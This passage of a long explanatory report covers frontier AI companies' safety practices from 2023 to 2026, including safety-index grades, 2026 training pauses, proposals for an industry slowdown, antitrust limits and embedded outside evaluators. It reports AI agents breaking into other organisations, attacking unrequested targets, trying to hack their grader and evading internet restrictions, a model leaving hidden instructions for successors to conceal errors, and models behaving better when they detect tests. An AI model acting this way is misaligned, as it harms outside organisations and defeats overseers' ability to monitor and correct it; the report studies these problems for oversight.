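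OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers a partial explanation. OpenAI could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. The framework describes a growing set of automated tests, with slower expert studies to check that they measure the right things. Automated tests should save time on questions that a computer can mark, but they save much less when researchers have to watch people attempt a laboratory task with a model's help.

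A company that tests six models for one month each does as much testing as a company that tests one model for six months, but it is more likely to miss a danger that takes testers two months to find. It might apply what it learned from one model to the next, but only if the models are similar.

Anthropic's record shows why testing less often need not make the tests worse. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the old schedule led to rushed tests. It also admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but its judgment of the risk deserves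 more caution because it has an interest in playing those failures down.

Late safety documents are easier to verify than short testing periods, because anyone can compare publication dates. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Either company may have tested its model thoroughly, but people were using the models before outsiders could read the results.

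### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's index combines many such signs into grades. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded each company against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

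| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
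| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade in July, three stayed the same and Meta improved. That suggests some decline, but letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+, which is worth 2.3 points, by 0.02. The institute also added two indicators in July, on military use and on how companies respond to safety incidents, so a company could lose points for conduct that the index had not previously counted.

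Averages across the whole index are even harder to compare, because the set of companies changes. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies, and *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) lists seven for the summer of 2025. Adding Mistral lowered the July 2026 average from 1.39 to 1.27 without changing any other company's score.

The reviewers thought the companies' retreat from their pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His accusation goes further than Anthropic's text, in which the company says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promises do not cover. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the index as a sign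 that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments have created a lasting alternative.

Mistral objected that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so it cannot monitor users the way OpenAI can. The objection has some force for indicators about monitoring, but much less for the lack of a published framework or whistleblower policy, which Mistral could write whatever kind of model it sells. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek also did not answer the questionnaire, which may explain some of their low grades.

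Companies also earn credit in the index for some things that are not safety practices, such as taking part in the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which a careful company might disagree with. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that all seven agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. The institute also openly intends the grades to create reputational pressure, which is a reason to read the evidence behind them as well as the grades themselves.

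The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. New indicators and new companies account for part of the fall. Because the index measures only disclosure, a developer could score well and still take large risks.

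### What 272 experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts on how dangerous competition might be. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's answers and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and use AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

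Assuming companies and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating on the list. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance.

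The experts also considered a future with "pragmatic mitigations". They still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe and five of them more than 10%, but competitive dynamics was not among those five. The panel therefore seems to think that practical measures could reduce the danger from racing by more than a third.

These percentages summarise beliefs, and they are hard to interpret because the definition of catastrophe covers more than a million deaths but also financial losses above $100 billion. Alphabet lost about that much market value in a day after Bard's mistake in 2023, and few people would call that a catastrophe, though the experts may not have had falling share prices in mind. The panel also included people who already worried about races, such as Stephen Cave, who had warned about the rhetoric of an AI race in 2018. The study is a forecast from one point in time,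 so it cannot show whether companies had become less careful since 2024.

### Signs of more attention

Developers also publish safety material that did not exist in 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but still published a report on whether the model might sabotage people's work. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests for models that scheme against their developers, and OpenAI with strong outside testing and regular reports on misuse.

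Longer reports do not necessarily mean more caution. New laws explain part of the growth, since the institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A company may also need 100 more pages because its model can do more dangerous things. A more useful test is whether a reader could find a reason in the report to disagree with the decision to release the model.

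Restricted releases are stronger evidence, because they reduce sales. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos only to a small number of trusted organisations. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write programs to exploit them. Some runs cost under $50. Several developers also paused some of their training or testing later in 2026. But a company that restricts a far more dangerous model than any it had in 2024 may be no more cautious than it was then, because the same standard would now require more restrictions.

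Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 is hard to fit into a single trend. Within about a week, it narrowed its promise to delay and refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Overall, companies' written promises to stop have clearly weakened, while testing and disclosure have increased at some companies and decreased at others.

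### Was competition the cause?

Companies loosened their promises as competition intensified, but the timing alone does not show that competition was the cause. The best evidence for a link is that OpenAI and Anthropic refer to their rivals' behaviour in the policies themselves. This evidence is incomplete, because a company that found a safeguard too expensive might prefer to blame its competitors.

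Other causes could have produced some of the same changes. Two weeks before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company approaching a limit has a reason to revise it, even if it has no competitors. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, which is plausible given how little anyone knew in 2023 about the models of 2026.

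The dispute with the Defense Department shows that competition can both undermine a company's refusal and reward it. OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the department turned against Anthropic, which supports the view that one company's refusal may achieve little. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so some customers apparently favored the company for refusing.

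John Hennessy admitted that Google had considered Bard too immature to show before ChatGPT changed its plans. His admission is still more direct evidence of competitive pressure than anything known about the frameworks, though it concerned a product's quality more than catastrophic risk. OpenAI would provide a similarly clear case if it ever lowered its safeguards under the April 2025 clause, because it would have to announce the change and show that its safeguards remained stronger than the rival's. Researchers studying testing time would need dated records from several developers to see whether tests became shorter just after a competitor's launch or had been getting shorter already.

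## 2026: companies pause, and propose to slow down together

Before 2026, when a developer held something back, it was usually a single product, as with OpenAI's GPT-2. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped parts of their training and testing because their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Their chief executives then called on the whole industry to slow down together.

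### What the two companies stopped

In July a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

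The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Amodei's later announcement and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Associated Press. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards its successes.

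| Company and date of the news | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
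| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

The late September pause was the broadest. Press Trust of India (2026) reported that OpenAI ordered it after an agent got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which follows TechCrunch's reporting, mentions a series of incidents that included the chatbot incident, so both accounts may be right. It describes the pause in the past tense, which suggests that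 OpenAI has resumed at least some of the paused work.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had reached its first customers on 3 September. After Anthropic's S-1 appeared in late October, Mowshowitz was looking ahead to a 6.2 version, so at least some observers expected OpenAI to replace the shelved model fairly soon.

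Both companies kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to slow this work, not stop it, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed training its next model.

### How much the pauses prove

OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. But each company decided for itself what to stop, how long to wait and whether it had fixed the problem. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit may have helped decide to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not have to publish its decisions.

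Governments can also force a company to pause. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities.

The summer pauses are also weak evidence of how companies treat risks to outsiders in general. Investigators could trace the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI within days, and a second attack that summer would have badly damaged the company's reputation, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to stop. It would have less reason to stop for a danger that nobody had noticed, or that nobody could trace to its models.

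Anthropic's delay in November is a better test because it came before any harm. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The company's published policy commits it to delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have contained the risk, so it probably did more than it had promised.

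Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from training and inference to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. This may matter more than the delay, because the extra weeks help only if people use them for this work. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough in January.

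Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be about half its lead. But Anthropic could finish less than six weeks late, because its smaller research projects continue during the delay. Suppose pretraining would normally take 120 days, and experiments during the delay shorten it by 10%. Anthropic would then finish 30 days late instead of 42. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, though other news may also have moved them.

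Amodei made the announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. A longer wait would be expected if the need for money had been making the founders hurry, but also after a summer of alarming incidents, so it doesn't yet show which of the two mattered.

Anthropic will also try a voluntary 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

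### The letter and the essay

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company gave few details but pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove they had slowed down.

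Employees took up the idea on 28 July in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories at launch from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. The number later reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools for "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. That made the letter easy for an executive to sign,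 since it did not commit any company to change anything.

Amodei went further on 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that had attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

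People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei says it made little sense then because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so developers would have learned little from them about how to control a dangerous one. Current models show both behaviors, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

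He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting access close to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
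3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. This step makes a slowdown easier to check, but it does not slow anything by itself.

### How others replied

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address either of Amodei's worries, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

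Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model as evidence of its care. His position has some logic, since companies don't need an agreement if each can be trusted to wait, but Meta, too, decided alone how long to wait.

Donald Trump refused. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His refusal matters for the second step because Amodei expects to need the government's help with it.

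On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published a second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability, but left open who would enforce this.

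### Wanting a joint slowdown but refusing to go first

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of the plan had to apply to the whole industry. He also reports that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

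The two positions can be consistent. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of that game, a company would sign an agreement that raised its earnings from 5 to 8 but refuse to slow down alone, because its earnings would fall to 2.

A company could propose a joint slowdown insincerely, expecting never to get one and enjoying the good publicity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider Anthropic's June proposal genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it accepts burdens that would make an agreement more likely, such as letting in evaluators who can embarrass it or supporting a law that would bind it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken some steps of this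 kind, though they are much smaller than slowing down for a year.

The terms of an agreement also matter, because a slowdown tends to preserve the current ranking. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had the best model on offer in late October, and OpenAI was its closest rival. Both would keep their lead if everyone slowed equally. Meta is further behind and would lose time it needs to catch up, which may help explain Zuckerberg's reply. But Musk's company is also behind, and he supported Amodei, so rank cannot fully explain how each leader responded.

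In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. The answer would show whether the main obstacle is getting others to agree, or whether Amodei would prefer to continue even if everyone else were willing to stop.

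Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that others copy, which he calls a "race to the top", and he thinks this works best for the company in front. He admits that this creates a further difficulty, because staying in front speeds up the whole field, but a long delay would reduce the influence that Anthropic hopes to use for safety. A company can use the argument about losing influence to put off slowing down indefinitely.

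### What antitrust law allows

Even willing companies might break the law by slowing down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". If three developers agreed not to release a stronger model for six months, their customers would have less to choose from and might pay more. A court could see this as much like three oil companies agreeing to pump less.

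*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts presume the harm and do not consider justifications. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm to it. Even then, a company might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it saved lives, because the court is weighing effects on competition.

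Felstead applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers are told and do the same, and all of them resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. The scheme has four versions.

| Version | How the pause comes about | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
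|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
| Contract | Developers promise each other to pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause | Real, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

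Pauses that companies choose alone therefore face the fewest legal obstacles, but they are also the easiest to abandon. Anthropic needed no one's permission to wait until January. If it had offered to wait only in return for the same promise from OpenAI, the two companies would have come much closer to the contract in the table.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter has a similar problem. If OpenAI stopped competing with a rival that was close to AGI, it would be acting alone. But OpenAI also promised to assist that rival. The rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement to limit output.

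Felstead thinks most other safety cooperation is probably lawful. Companies can test each other's models, share incident reports and build models together for safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models. But companies would face legal trouble if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, even to pay for more research, or agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. Sharing planned release dates is also risky, which complicates a joint slowdown because release dates are among the first things the companies would want to discuss.

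Uncertainty can deter companies even from lawful cooperation. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, and private parties can all sue, and a private party that wins can normally collect three times its losses.

Felstead suggests several reforms:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects joint research from per se treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow a pause that responds to a specific danger, has a time limit and is open to review.
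- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about dangerous models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill. Its wording covers information and assistance, so it would probably not protect a pause.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research. This would be quicker than a new law but would not stop private lawsuits.

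The amendment is the most useful of these for a joint slowdown. It also carries the greatest risk of abuse, because two leading companies could agree to hold back a cheap new model and call it dangerous. Much would depend on who reviewed the agreement and whether they could test the model.

Even without a reform, companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, calls this more onerous than new guidelines, but it would be a small effort for companies of this size. A developer that blamed antitrust law for the lack of an agreement would be more convincing if it had asked the department first.

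Felstead thought a new law would be hard to pass because Congress was gridlocked. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have called for AI legislation, but that the White House may not be receptive.

### Checking a slowdown, and the talks with China

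Each company needs to know whether the others have slowed down before it keeps to a joint slowdown. Someone with access to a company's computing records can detect a long pretraining run fairly easily, because it occupies a huge number of chips for weeks. Small experiments are much harder to tell apart from ordinary work, yet they can also make the next model more capable. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be even harder to check, since an outsider would have to know when training ended and what each researcher then used the model for. This is why Amodei puts embedded evaluators first and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

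OpenAI has proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. A limit could then bar companies from going below a certain perplexity without better safeguards. But the figure depends on which text a company uses for the test. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the results are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

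A slowdown between countries is even harder to check. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in September, and on 25 September the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. At the end of that month Amodei welcomed the reporting channel and the White House's efforts to encourage further cooperation.

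If a Chinese company's agents attacked an American hospital by accident, officials could use such a channel to explain what happened before anyone mistook it for an act of war. But a channel that only passes on news of incidents does not limit what either country builds.

Amodei wants the US to seek an agreement with China while keeping its limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against the theft of models. He reasons that America can safely slow down only while it is comfortably ahead. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China would indeed be agreeing to stay behind, so it would accept only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than being second.

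An agreement would also need inspectors that both sides accept. An American evaluator with employee-like access to a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese evaluator with the same access to Anthropic, would see many of the technical secrets that the rules against model theft are meant to protect.

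## 2023 to 2026: outside evaluators inside the companies

Even within one country, an inspector has to see a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. Amodei's plan for a slowdown starts with outsiders who can do this inside each company. In 2026 only a few small groups, most of them nonprofits, had any experience of such work. They had begun by testing almost finished models for a few days or weeks.

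### From testing models to examining companies

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. ARC did not test the version the public received, and it did not fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary questions might miss. Judging the released model's dangers reliably would have required both, according to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, which said it had tried only informal tests with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and did not yet have formal agreements on access.

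Outside testing before release then became more common. Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers, tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release and published a separate paper on the results, according to its *18-month update* (2024). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3, its next major reasoning model, had received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

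METR also began to examine companies' reasoning and internal systems. It reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans for regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, found several new weaknesses, and reported on the work in March 2026.

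In May, METR (2026) criticised part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risks from automated AI research were low, partly because of a survey of how its staff used its models. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty answering such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could fully automate it.

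That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to examine its monitoring system. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers conducting a separate inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face got only six days in total, two on site at first and the rest over two further visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Better access would not have solved this problem without more people or more time.

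### What a test just before release misses

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a model that runs copies of itself without permission or tampers with its successor's training. Examining the final model would also have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

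Companies can also use a model internally for months without releasing it. METR later learned that three models Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November. An evaluator who saw only models about to be released would not have known how capable Anthropic's internal systems were.

Another of Apollo's reasons is that danger depends on how a company uses and supervises a model. One company could monitor every agent and have staff respond to the alarms, while another runs the same model with neither safeguard. A test of the model alone would give both companies the same result.

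Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better, which Apollo Research calls "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 1% of their tasks.

Training records can help because they show how the behaviour developed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research tested the model around its release in July 2026 and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Both findings can be true, but someone who read only Apollo's would not learn about the instructions OpenAI found.

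If a developer catches a model cheating and trains it until the cheating disappears, the model may have learned to hide it instead of stopping. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards it trained on, and the developer's response to warning signs. Britain's AI Security Institute has described a less intrusive approach, in which testers would return when a model in training passes the previous best, when a developer gives it a major new tool such as web search, or when outside research makes new uses possible.

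The main drawback of deeper access is the risk to trade secrets. Developers worry that evaluators could take what they learn to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is reasonable, since the same few evaluators work with several competing companies.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

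Anthropic gave METR much longer access to its research in 2026. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it supplied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its employees. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project had begun well before the company promised embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise.

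METR investigated whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much AI itself had contributed. On 5 November it reported that they were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

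In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's overall estimate was less precise, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. He writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. Internal data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend, although it raised the estimated speed only from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate.

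METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that AI had caused most of it. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers deserve some doubt, since METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a similar survey. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made half of all research work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, research overall would go about 1.8 times as fast.

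In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani list METR's main reservations. The acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can mark, to messier work. Anthropic might also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger. METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

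Readers outside Anthropic cannot settle these questions because the company redacted much of the evidence, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. For example, METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore has to take one of METR's most alarming conclusions largely on trust.

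McCandlish said Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a better safety argument than OpenAI had for hiding GPT-4's size, because a method for speeding up research could speed up a rival. But Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to remove the same passages, and only someone who has read them can judge how many of the cuts were needed for safety.

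McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He had seen the evidence, so his agreement is some confirmation, but he was speaking for a company about to sell shares. News of rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm the public, so Anthropic's decision to publish this finding does not show that it would publish one that could only hurt the company.

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's conditional promises to delay, because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Others could disagree, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below a doubling. McCandlish promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, its position under the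 policy, and new safety and security measures.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the programme to the promise of independent assessments it made in September's White House accord.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will check OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing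 the task properly.

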